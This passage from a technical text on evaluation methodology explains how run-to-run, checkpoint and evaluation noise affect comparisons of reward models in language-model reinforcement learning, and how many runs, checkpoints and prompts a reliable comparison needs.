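Scores from separate runs also contain evaluation noise. Subtracting the evaluation variance from the variance between runs leaves about 0.3 points of run-to-run noise on AMC and slightly more than one point on AIME 2024. Both estimates are rough because there were so few runs. The AMC runs were also very short, with about 13 weight updates using answers sampled in advance, so the policies had little opportunity to diverge.

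Reinforcement learning can amplify chance differences between runs, because a policy that happens to find a good kind of answer early will produce it more often and learn more from it. In Shang and colleagues' formatting experiment, about half of the runs succeeded. If success counts as 100 and failure as 0, the standard deviation between runs is about 50 points.

A researcher cannot calculate this variation from the answers of a single run. Wang's formula for prediction noise relies on the model sampling each answer independently, whereas a change of training seed can shift the results on many questions together. If each question's result has variance σ² and any two questions have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N questions is

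(σ²/N) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For example, with σ² = 0.125 and 500 questions, the standard deviation is 1.6 points if there is no correlation. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 3.9 points, and adding more questions would never bring it below 3.5.

### Whether checkpoint noise can replace repeated runs

Heineman and colleagues argue that checkpoint noise is a reasonable substitute for run-to-run noise when repeated training is too expensive. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in the order of their training data. For each test, they compared the variation between runs in each group with the variation between the last 20 checkpoints. The R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, so tests that varied more between checkpoints generally also varied more between runs.

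This is good evidence for using checkpoint noise to choose a test. It does not show that the two kinds of noise are equally large, because multiplying every value of one quantity by the same number does not change R². The next table gives invented standard deviations in points.

| Test | Between checkpoints | Between runs, case 1 | Between runs, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
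| R | 3.0 | 1.5 | 12.0 |

The checkpoints look the same in both cases, and R² is exactly 1. A two-point lead on test Q would be fairly convincing in the first case but almost meaningless in the second.

Differences between the tests may also account for much of the correlation. A test with few questions, or with scores close to zero, has large relative variation from any source. The correlation therefore provides little information about two reward models compared on a single test, where those features are the same for both.

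Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's last 20 scores before measuring the variation between runs. This removed most of the checkpoint noise from the comparison, and the remaining variation is the part that averaging over checkpoints does not remove. For example, if an unlucky start leaves a run two points below the others, every late checkpoint scores about two points too low, and so does their average, even though the scores may vary little from one checkpoint to the next.

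Evaluation noise is also an unreliable substitute for noise between training runs. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If evaluation noise were the only source of differences, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher on one test of factual questions and lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. The relationship between evaluation noise and seed noise therefore varies by test.

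Wang draws a different conclusion from this, arguing that variation between seeds is the wrong standard for statistical significance because a seed that makes training fail produces a real and very significant difference. That is right for judging which of two finished policies is better. But a developer choosing a reward model needs to know how the next policy will turn out, so a failed run is part of the result.

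The argument for using variation between checkpoints in place of variation between runs is weakest in reinforcement learning. In the experiment of Shang and colleagues, runs differed hugely, but once a policy had settled into success or failure, its scores could stay almost constant. A policy learns from its own answers, so chance early in training can change what it later learns from. This could not happen in the same way to the 20 models of Heineman and colleagues, which all learned from the same collection of text.

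Checkpoint noise is still useful as a lower bound on the noise in a comparison between runs. If a researcher compares one checkpoint from each of two runs, the difference includes the checkpoint noise of both, plus any variation between runs. A lead that is small compared with the checkpoint noise is therefore not convincing, and the researcher can find this out without training another policy. Even a lead much larger than the checkpoint noise may disappear when the runs are repeated.

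## Published comparisons that report one checkpoint per reward model

Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint trained with each reward model. Frick and colleagues, who built the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, judged only the finished policies. Neither result shows whether the reward models would have ranked in the same order earlier or later in training.

### RewardBench 2 and the best intermediate checkpoint

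Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They averaged each policy's results over nine tests and reported the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The starting model scored 54.1.

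| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but very inaccurate | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models of a different lineage came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This model and Tulu 3 both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but different organizations trained them further.

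Among the nine reward models in the top row, accuracy made almost no difference to policy score. The correlation was about −0.25, and the highest policy score, 60.7, came from a reward model with the second-lowest accuracy. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues had also found that reward models of different accuracy performed similarly in PPO.

These nine policy scores are too close together to rank the reward models. They span 1.2 points and have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest and lowest of nine draws from a normal distribution differ by about three standard deviations on average, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points could produce the whole spread even if the policies were equally good.

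Reporting the best checkpoint may also have made the reward models look more alike. If one policy's score rises to 60 and then falls to 50, and another's rises to 60 and stays there, both reward models are reported at 60. Malik and colleagues had to evaluate other checkpoints to find the best one, and those scores would show whether any of the nine policies declined.

The drop is much larger for reward models of a different lineage. The policy trained with the best of the three scored 3.1 points below the policy trained with the worst of the nine. Malik and colleagues repeated the training for these reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Extra runs give a reward model more chances at a high score, so picking the best checkpoint is unlikely to have caused the drop.

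The same three reward models did best of all 17 at picking the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from that policy. Their lower ranking after PPO could be an example of a crossing, but it could also come from the different optimization methods or the different sets of tests in the two experiments. Scores from early PPO checkpoints would be better evidence, because they would come from the same method and tests as the later scores.

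### Preference Proxy Evaluations and one finished policy

Frick and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer at a randomly chosen rank, the same for every reward model, became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.

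The reward models scored only answers from the starting policy, so the experiment could not show whether any of them would become less accurate as the policy changed during training. Frick and colleagues caution that algorithms such as PPO, which keep sampling new answers, may lead to more overoptimization and need different qualities in a reward model.

Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models, casting about 190 votes per pair. If two policies are equally good, the standard error of the win rate is

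√(0.5 × 0.5 / 190) = 3.6 percentage points,

which gives a 95% margin of about ±7 points. (Counting ties as half a win would make it somewhat smaller.) The highest-rated of the nine policies had a score of 1216 and the lowest-rated 1172. On the Elo scale, this gap corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, so even the votes between these two policies would usually not be enough to tell them apart.

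Fitting one set of ratings to all 12,190 votes is more precise, because each policy's rating then depends on about 2,000 votes. Each rating has an interval of about ten points either side, so the difference between two ratings has a margin of about 14 points. Of the 36 pairs among the nine policies, 23 differ by more than that. The top policy's rating differs by more than the margin from those of the six lowest policies, but not from those of the two just below it.

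These margins cover only the voting, not the variation between training runs. For example, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a policy rated 31 points higher than the one from the 20-billion-parameter version. The votes are good evidence that the first policy is better, but one run of each cannot show that the smaller model usually trains better policies. Four of the nine policies were rated 2 to 6 points below the starting policy, which is well within the margin, and earlier checkpoints might have been better or worse.

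Studies that report one checkpoint per reward model rarely repeat their runs because training is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues note in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that training a language model with a reward model can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The uncertainty in the policy ratings also affects conclusions about static accuracy. Frick and colleagues tested which measurements on fixed answers best predicted the nine ratings, and reported a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. With only nine policies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many measurements and several ways of combining them. The highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate, like the highest of many checkpoint scores.

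### How much the maximum overstates quality

Suppose a policy has the same true quality q at K checkpoints, and each measured score is q plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score is then on average q + c_K·σ, where

c_K = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

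| Number of checkpoints, K | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, c_K (standard deviations above the mean) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

With ten checkpoints, noise of 3 points raises the expected maximum by 4.6 points, and noise of 1 point raises it by 1.5. If reward model A's run has 3 points of noise and reward model B's has 1, A's expected maximum is about 3 points higher even though the two policies are equally good on average.

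The two biases cancel on average if both runs have equal noise and the same number of checkpoints, but not if one reward model gets more attempts. With noise of 2 points and ten checkpoints per hyperparameter setting, trying five settings for A and one for B gives A an advantage of about 1.4 points.

The bias also affects comparisons between a selected score and one that was not selected in the same way. Malik and colleagues report that their best PPO policy outperformed Tulu 3 8B DPO, a policy trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, by 60.7 to 60.3. But 60.7 is the highest of 17 scores, each the best of several checkpoints. The scores for the nine similar reward models average 60.1, slightly below the DPO policy's score.

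Some of the advantage from picking the maximum can be real. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality between checkpoints (checkpoint noise) and ε the standard deviation of the evaluation noise. On average, the checkpoint with the highest measured score appears to be

c_K · √(τ² + ε²)

better than the run's average, while its true quality is only

c_K · τ² / √(τ² + ε²)

better. With ten checkpoints and a total noise of 3 points, the apparent gain is 4.6 points in every case. The real gain is zero if all the noise comes from evaluation, 2.3 points if evaluation and true quality contribute equal variance, and the full 4.6 if all of it comes from true quality.

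Two policies of similar quality on the same test usually have similar evaluation noise. If scores vary three times as much across one run's checkpoints as across the other's, much of the difference probably comes from changes in the policy's true quality. A developer could then benefit from the less steady run by keeping one of its good checkpoints, if the evaluation is precise enough to find one.

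### Correlated checkpoints

Scores from the same run are rarely independent, because the checkpoints usually answer the same questions and neighbouring policies are similar. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias becomes

c_K · σ · √(1 − ρ).

The shared part of the noise raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, which reduces the noisier run's advantage in the earlier example from about 3 points to 1.5. The reported score still includes the shared error.

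In practice, neighbouring checkpoints are more strongly correlated than distant ones, which lowers the bias. Fifty checkpoints that form ten clusters of five nearly identical policies have a bias of about 1.54 standard deviations, the same as ten independent checkpoints, compared with 2.25 for fifty independent checkpoints. A strong trend also lowers the bias, because a checkpoint ten points below the peak has little chance of getting the highest score through noise of 2 points. Averaging the five best scores, as Raychev and colleagues did in addition to reporting peaks, reduces the bias, but for 50 independent scores the average is still about 1.7 standard deviations too high.

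### Apparent gains that disappear on new questions

Researchers can measure the bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and evaluating it on another. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) did this for 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Each run had between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and the typical gap between the best and worst was 3.5 points. They split the test questions into random halves, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves.

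The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half of the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34). Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and evaluating on the same questions.

In 60 runs on mathematics, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints using separate validation questions. Increasing the number of these questions from 32 to about 310 raised the chosen checkpoints' test accuracy by 0.32 points, but they were still only 0.01 points better than the final checkpoints (−0.33 to +0.35). In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, with the procedure fixed in advance and 1,024 validation questions, the chosen checkpoints were 0.09 points better than the final ones (−0.06 to +0.22). Because the intervals include both small gains and small losses, Chang and colleagues consider it unresolved whether choosing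 a checkpoint is better than keeping the final one.

Choosing a checkpoint may be more useful in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning policies can end well below their peaks, as some did in the story-writing experiment. Chang and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward model to exploit, so their results are better evidence that reusing questions inflates gains than that choosing a checkpoint is pointless.

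Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained three small policies on school mathematics problems, saving ten checkpoints in each of three runs, and tested them on four harder sets of problems. The checkpoint with the highest validation reward beat the last checkpoint in six of the 12 comparisons and lost in the other six. It scored 0.1 points lower on average.

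Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing a checkpoint using only training records. It averages the reward over recent questions on which the policy was least certain. The checkpoints chosen this way beat the last checkpoint in eight of the 12 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. However, the researchers set the percentage of questions to include separately for each policy, which could inflate the gain if the test results influenced those settings.

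The scores used to choose a checkpoint can be off by several points when the test set is small. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Verma initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. The checkpoint at step 750 answered 66.7% correctly on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, drops of 11 and 7 points. The ranking of some neighbouring checkpoints also changed.

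The first score corresponds to 24 correct answers out of 36, while a policy with a true accuracy of 55.6% would average 20. A 36-question score has a standard error of about 8 points, so the two drops are 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors. Chance could have produced either drop without any selection. But both are in the direction expected from selection, and they are about as large as the bias from picking the best of five equally good checkpoints.

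Even with more questions (500 per dataset), two evaluations of the same version of the policy gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma lists possible causes, such as different question files, search tools or rules for matching answers, but has not settled which result is right. If the procedure changed between evaluating reward model A's policy and reward model B's, the effect could be just as large.

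### When the best checkpoint is a fair target

Comparing the best checkpoints is reasonable because developers choose which one to release. A comparison of final checkpoints would penalise a reward model for a late decline even if the developer would have stopped training before it. Choosing a checkpoint separately for each reward model also gives slower ones time to catch up, and trying several hyperparameters avoids favouring a reward model that happens to suit the default settings. Nguyen and colleagues add that the last checkpoint is not guaranteed to be a good policy.

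What the developer actually gets is the true quality of the checkpoint that a particular rule selects. Let s_A be the step that the rule selects in a run with reward model A, and s_B the step it selects with B. The difference that matters is

average of q_A(s_A) − average of q_B(s_B),

over repeated runs and repeated choices. This can have a different sign from the difference between the true peaks. Suppose A's policy has a quality of 66 at one checkpoint and 60 at all the others, while B's has a quality of 64 throughout. A has the higher peak. But if the rule finds that peak only half the time, A's average is 63, and B is the better choice.

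A comparison is fair only if the researcher chooses checkpoints by a rule that a developer could follow in practice. If the developer will have no reference evaluator during training, the researcher should not use one to choose the checkpoints. The researcher can choose them by the reward model's own score, but should then count any loss from overoptimization, because the developer would suffer it too.

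Both reward models also need the same number of checkpoints at the same spacing, the same number of hyperparameter settings and runs, and the same evaluation procedure. If the developer could keep the starting policy, it should be one of the candidates. The worst reward model tested by Malik and colleagues had a best score of 38.0, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy, so a developer who could keep that policy would have lost only the resources used for training.

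Finally, the researcher should choose the checkpoints on one set of prompts and report their quality on another. Chang and colleagues recommend fixing the choices before looking at any results on the second set. If there are too few prompts for two large sets, the researcher can split them in half, choose checkpoints on each half, evaluate them on the other, and average the two results. The researcher may choose different checkpoints on the two halves, so the average estimates how well the selection rule works with half the prompts, not the quality of any one checkpoint.

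## How many checkpoints, evaluations and runs a comparison needs

Evaluating a second checkpoint reduces evaluation noise and checkpoint noise, and training another run reduces both of these as well as the noise between runs. A formula for the combined noise shows which kind of repetition helps most and how many runs a reliable ranking needs.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose a researcher trains S runs with one reward model, takes K checkpoints from each run and evaluates each checkpoint M times. Each score is

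score = q + run deviation + checkpoint deviation + evaluation error,

where q is the reward model's true average quality over the chosen stretch of training. All scores from a run share one run deviation, and all evaluations of a checkpoint share one checkpoint deviation. The evaluation error is new each time. If the three have standard deviations σ_run, σ_ckpt and σ_eval, the average of all the scores has variance

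V = σ_run²/S + σ_ckpt²/(S·K_eff) + σ_eval²/(S·K·M).

This follows because the variances of independent errors add, and averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. K_eff is the effective number of checkpoints, which is smaller than K when neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

An arm is the set of runs trained with one reward model. The difference between two independent arms has variance 2V, so its standard error is √(2V).

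The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The runs are independent, and the three standard deviations are the same in both arms.
- Each evaluation makes fresh errors, at every checkpoint.
- Quality has no trend within the chosen stretch of training, so checkpoints vary around a constant level.

If there is a trend, the average still describes the policy's average quality over that stretch. But estimating σ_ckpt without removing the trend counts steady improvement as noise.

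The number of evaluations matters only through the product K·M. For a fixed total number of evaluations, evaluating more checkpoints once each is therefore better than evaluating fewer checkpoints repeatedly, as long as the extra checkpoints come from the same stretch of training.

### The effective number of checkpoints

Suppose the correlation between neighbouring checkpoint deviations is ρ, and the correlation between checkpoints j places apart is ρ^j. Among K checkpoints there are K − j pairs at distance j. Adding up their covariances gives

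K_eff = K / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/K) ρ^j], with j running from 1 to K − 1.

| Checkpoints, K | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

For long series, K_eff is approximately K(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The approximation is poor for short series with high correlation. For example, it gives about 0.5 for ten checkpoints with ρ = 0.9, which would mean that ten checkpoints hold less information than one.

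Saving checkpoints more often adds little information. For a stretch of training with ten checkpoints and ρ = 0.5, halving the spacing gives 20 checkpoints but raises the correlation between neighbours to √0.5, or about 0.71. K_eff therefore rises only from 3.8 to 4.0. Covering twice as much training at the original spacing would raise K_eff to 7.1, provided that quality had no trend over the longer stretch.

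The correlation between neighbouring scores on a training curve underestimates ρ, because fresh evaluation errors make the scores less alike than the policies are. With σ_ckpt = 1.5, σ_eval = 1 and ρ = 0.5, that correlation is only 0.5 × 2.25/3.25, or 0.35. Using 0.35 as ρ would give a K_eff of about 5 for ten checkpoints instead of 3.8. Researchers can correct for this by estimating σ_eval from repeated evaluations of a few checkpoints. The variance within a short series is also too low on average, because correlated checkpoints move together. For ten checkpoints with ρ = 0.5, it captures about 82% of σ_ckpt².

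### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. The standard deviation is 2 points between runs, 1.5 between checkpoints and 1 between evaluations, and the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.5. Reward model A is truly better than B by 2 points throughout. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of measuring the wrong order is Φ(−2/SE), where SE is the standard error of the difference.

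| Runs per arm | Checkpoints per run | Evaluations per checkpoint | Standard error (points) | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.81 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.56 | 29% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.06 | 26% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 2.83 | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.69 | 23% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.37 | 7% |

With one run per arm, the standard error is at least √(2 × 2²), or 2.83 points, however many checkpoints are evaluated. Two runs per arm with one checkpoint each give a smaller standard error.

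In the same example, noise can make a constant lead look like a reversal. If the researcher has one run per arm and both runs happen to be exactly average, checkpoint and evaluation noise give each measured difference a standard deviation of 2.55 points around A's true lead of 2 points. B will then appear ahead at about one checkpoint in five.

### The error from a fixed set of prompts

Most studies evaluate every checkpoint on the same prompts, which breaks the assumption of fresh errors. All the scores then share the same data noise, so averaging over checkpoints and runs does not reduce it. The variance of the difference becomes

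2V + ω²/N,

where N is the number of prompts and ω is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference in expected score between the two arms.

Suppose ω is 22 points and the test has 500 prompts. The extra error is then 22/√500, or about one point. With five runs of ten checkpoints, this raises the standard error from 1.37 to 1.70 points and the chance of the wrong order from 7% to 12%. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be about one point. Only adding prompts reduces this remaining error, and halving it takes four times as many.

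A researcher could instead draw new prompts for each checkpoint and give both policies the same ones. The data noise would then average out along with the rest of the evaluation noise. If the developer cares only about the prompts in the test, there is no data noise, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory test with published questions.

### Two different claims

"Reward model A beat reward model B" can mean that these particular trained policies differ, or that training with A generally gives better policies than training with B. The two claims have different standard errors.

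The worked example has one run per arm and ten checkpoints per run. The standard error is √(2 × 0.685), or 1.17 points, for the difference between these two particular runs, and 3.06 points for the difference between the two reward models in general. More checkpoints and evaluations would shrink the first standard error towards zero, apart from the data noise, but could not reduce the second below 2.83 points.

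The number of prompts needed for the first claim follows from a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller. For a paired comparison with M answers to each prompt from each policy, at a significance level of 5% and with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, it comes to

N = 7.85 · (ω² + s_A²/M + s_B²/M) / δ²,

where s_A² and s_B² are the prediction variances of the two policies. Take ω² = 0.05, s_A² = s_B² = 0.12 and a difference of 2 points. The test then needs about 5,700 prompts with one answer each, or 1,600 with eight answers each. No number of answers brings it below about 980.

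For the second claim, researchers who analyse repeated training runs use the run as the unit of replication. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines a replicate as a training run from one initialization seed, and treats the run's checkpoints as repeated measurements of it. The analysis either gives each run its own random offset, which corresponds to the run deviation in the formula above, or calculates standard errors clustered by run. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses three training seeds as replicates and never counts resampled results from one checkpoint as additional replicates.

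Ignoring this rule can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose that A and B are equally good in the worked example, and a researcher with one run per arm treats ten checkpoint scores from each as independent observations in a t-test. The estimated standard error would be about 0.75 points when the real one is 3.06, so the researcher would find a significant difference about 60% of the time instead of 5%.

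The simplest remedy is to average the checkpoints within each run and then compare the run averages. With only one run per reward model, each side has a single average, so the study cannot estimate the variation between runs or tell whether that variation explains the difference between the reward models.

### The number of runs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. At the 5% level, a result is significant if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If v is the variance of one run's average score, the standard error with S runs per arm is √(2v/S), so

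S = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2v / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference. In the worked example, v is 4.69 with ten checkpoints per run, and a difference of 2 points requires 19 runs per arm. With one checkpoint per run, it requires 29. With unlimited checkpoints, it would still require 16.

At the speed that Agnihotri and Kapoor reported for their small policy, two arms of 19 runs would take about 720 processor-hours.

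A just-significant result falls well short of 80% power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed for 80% power to detect the measured gap. For two models that differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 HellaSwag questions (p = 0.049), the ratio was about one half. If the true gap were exactly 0.46 points, a repeat of the test would fail to detect it about half the time. The same reasoning applies to the number of runs.

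Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, set out this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning. Because they used a t distribution rather than a normal one, they calculated the power for each number of runs instead of solving a formula. In one example, they compared two versions of an algorithm that controls a simulated running body. A pilot study with five runs of each gave average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference were that size, a test for improvement in one direction would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per version and 19% of the time with ten. A test that allows for either version being better would need about 13 runs of each to match the error rate for ten. Colas et al. then trained ten of each and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

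Verma applies the normal formula to reinforcement learning of language models. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the numbers are:

| True difference (points) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 2 | 99 |

The required number of runs is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs. With three runs per arm, the standard error is 4.1 points, so a 5-point gain is only 1.2 standard errors. This does not support a caption in Verma's book that describes a 5-point gain as already defensible with three seeds.

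Other training methods can be just as noisy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds for a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. At the 90% power used there, the formula gives 17, 46 and 102 runs per arm for differences of 5, 3 and 2 points. The noise also depended on the outcome measured, as accuracy varied between three seeds but the model reasoned in Greek every time with all three.

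The standard deviation in the formula must come from separate runs, as Verma stresses, and must be calculated from the same kind of score that the planned comparison will use. In the worked example, the standard deviation between runs is 2.7 points when each run is scored at one checkpoint and 2.2 points when each run's score is averaged over ten checkpoints. Both figures already include the remaining checkpoint and evaluation noise, so a researcher who measures them directly should not add that noise again.

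Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that training with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation between seeds, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about seven. This helps only if the reward models rank in the same order under compressed training as under the training the developer will use.

Choosing the better of two reward models takes fewer runs than proving that it is better. In the worked example, with five runs per arm, the better reward model has the higher average 93% of the time, but the difference is significant only about 25% of the time. A developer who has to use one of the two can pick the one with the higher average. The chance of picking the worse one is below 10% with four runs per arm and below 5% with seven.

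### Small numbers of runs

The normal formula treats the standard deviation as known. When a researcher estimates it from only a few runs, a t distribution accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares pairs of training runs. Its threshold for significance is 4.303 standard errors with three pairs and 2.571 with six, compared with 1.96 in the normal formula. An interval from three pairs is therefore more than twice as wide as the normal formula implies.

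Using the t distribution instead of the normal formula matters most when there are few runs. In the worked example, it raises the requirement only from 19 runs per arm to 20. With three runs per arm and Verma's standard deviation of 5 points, it raises the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from about 11 points to about 15.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different variances. It divides the difference in averages by √(s_A²/S + s_B²/S), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations measured in each arm. To measure false alarm rates, they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random into two groups. With small groups, the rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's test and about 10% for intervals computed by resampling the runs.

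A comparison of training runs can produce a false alarm. In one test, two groups of five runs differed significantly (p = 0.031), although both groups used the same algorithm and settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, had shown the same effect by splitting ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five. About six of the 126 possible splits should look significant by chance.

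A small pilot study tends to underestimate how many runs are needed. The standard deviation measured from five runs is on average 6% too low, and it is often much further off. Colas and colleagues give an example in which an estimate that is 40% too low leads a researcher to plan seven runs per arm when 17 are necessary. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which few people training language models could afford. A cheaper precaution is to plan with a pessimistic estimate. With five pilot runs in each arm, we can be 80% confident that the true standard deviation is less than 1.32 times the measured one. In the worked example, even if the pilot measured the standard deviation correctly, multiplying it by 1.32 would raise the planned number from 20 runs per arm to 33.

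The t-test also assumes roughly normal scores, and scores from reinforcement learning can be far from normal. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on stored answers to arithmetic problems with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points across 16 runs, but the best run reached 80% and the other 15 averaged gains of about 0.4 points. A researcher with only three of these runs, chosen at random, would have missed the successful one 81% of the time and concluded that the training did almost nothing. Random rewards are an extreme case, but when runs either succeed or fail, the share that succeed is more informative than the average.

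### Pairing

A researcher can pair the training seeds of the two arms as well as the test prompts.

Kotawala analysed 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that, when both models answer the same questions, an unpaired analysis typically needs 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. In theory, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ here is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question.

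This saving is easy to miscalculate. In Kotawala's example, two models answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.3, and the correct number of questions is 1,028. Several common calculators give 736 for each model, and multiplying this by 1 − 0.3 gives 515, about half the correct number. The result is too low because it uses the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference between the scores, which includes both models' variances.

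Shared training seeds reduce run-to-run noise. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, the two runs in a pair have the same initial weights and the same order of data, so the effects of these choices cancel if they are the same for both runs. If the run averages within a pair have correlation r, the number of pairs needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² · 2v(1 − r) / Δ².

With r = 0.5, the worked example needs 10 pairs, or 12 with the t correction, instead of 20 independent runs per arm. With r = 0, pairing slightly increases the requirement, to 21 pairs, because a paired test provides less information for estimating the noise.

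Shared seeds may help less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because each policy learns from its own answers. Two policies trained with different reward models start to differ after the first update, and the shared seed then determines less and less of what happens in training. Using the same seeds takes no extra work, but a researcher should measure r from the completed pairs before planning on fewer runs.

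### Tests at every checkpoint

Testing the difference at every checkpoint to find a crossing raises the chance of a false alarm. When the reward models are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The runs of Raychev and colleagues usually have 46 evaluated checkpoints after step zero, and with that many independent tests the chance is 91%.

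Checkpoints from the same runs are not independent, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but makes false alarms come in groups. If the runs trained with reward model A happen to turn out well, A can have a statistically significant lead at 20 checkpoints in a row, and those 20 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. It also works for correlated tests, but is then stricter than necessary. With ten checkpoints, each test must reach the 0.5% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. In the worked example, detecting the difference at any given checkpoint with 80% power then takes 49 runs per arm, compared with 19 for a single test on the average of the ten checkpoints.

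With very few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance almost impossible to reach. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* reports 20 comparisons with three pairs of runs each. The correction raised the significance threshold from 4.303 to 19.962 standard errors, and no candidate setting was significantly better than both its neighbours.

A permutation test makes better use of correlated checkpoints because it keeps each run's checkpoints together, which accounts for their correlation. The researcher reassigns whole runs to the two arms in every possible way and records the largest absolute difference at any checkpoint for each assignment. The measured maximum is significant if it exceeds 95% of these values. With three runs per arm there are only 20 assignments, and swapping the two arms gives the same absolute difference, so the p-value cannot be lower than 10%. Significance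 at the 5% level requires at least four runs per arm.

Adding runs until the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check of the results is another chance for one. Some thresholds remain valid whenever the researcher stops, but in Kotawala's analysis of leaderboards they were about twice as large as the usual ones. If the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, the usual threshold is enough.

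To show a crossing, a researcher must show that A is better in an early stretch of training and that B is better in a late one. If the researcher chooses both stretches in advance, each test can use the ordinary 5% level, because the researcher claims this crossing only if both tests are significant. Both tests must also be significant when the crossing is real, and giving each 90% power guarantees at least an 80% chance of that. With leads of 2 points in opposite directions and the noise of the worked example, this takes about 26 runs per arm, including the t correction.

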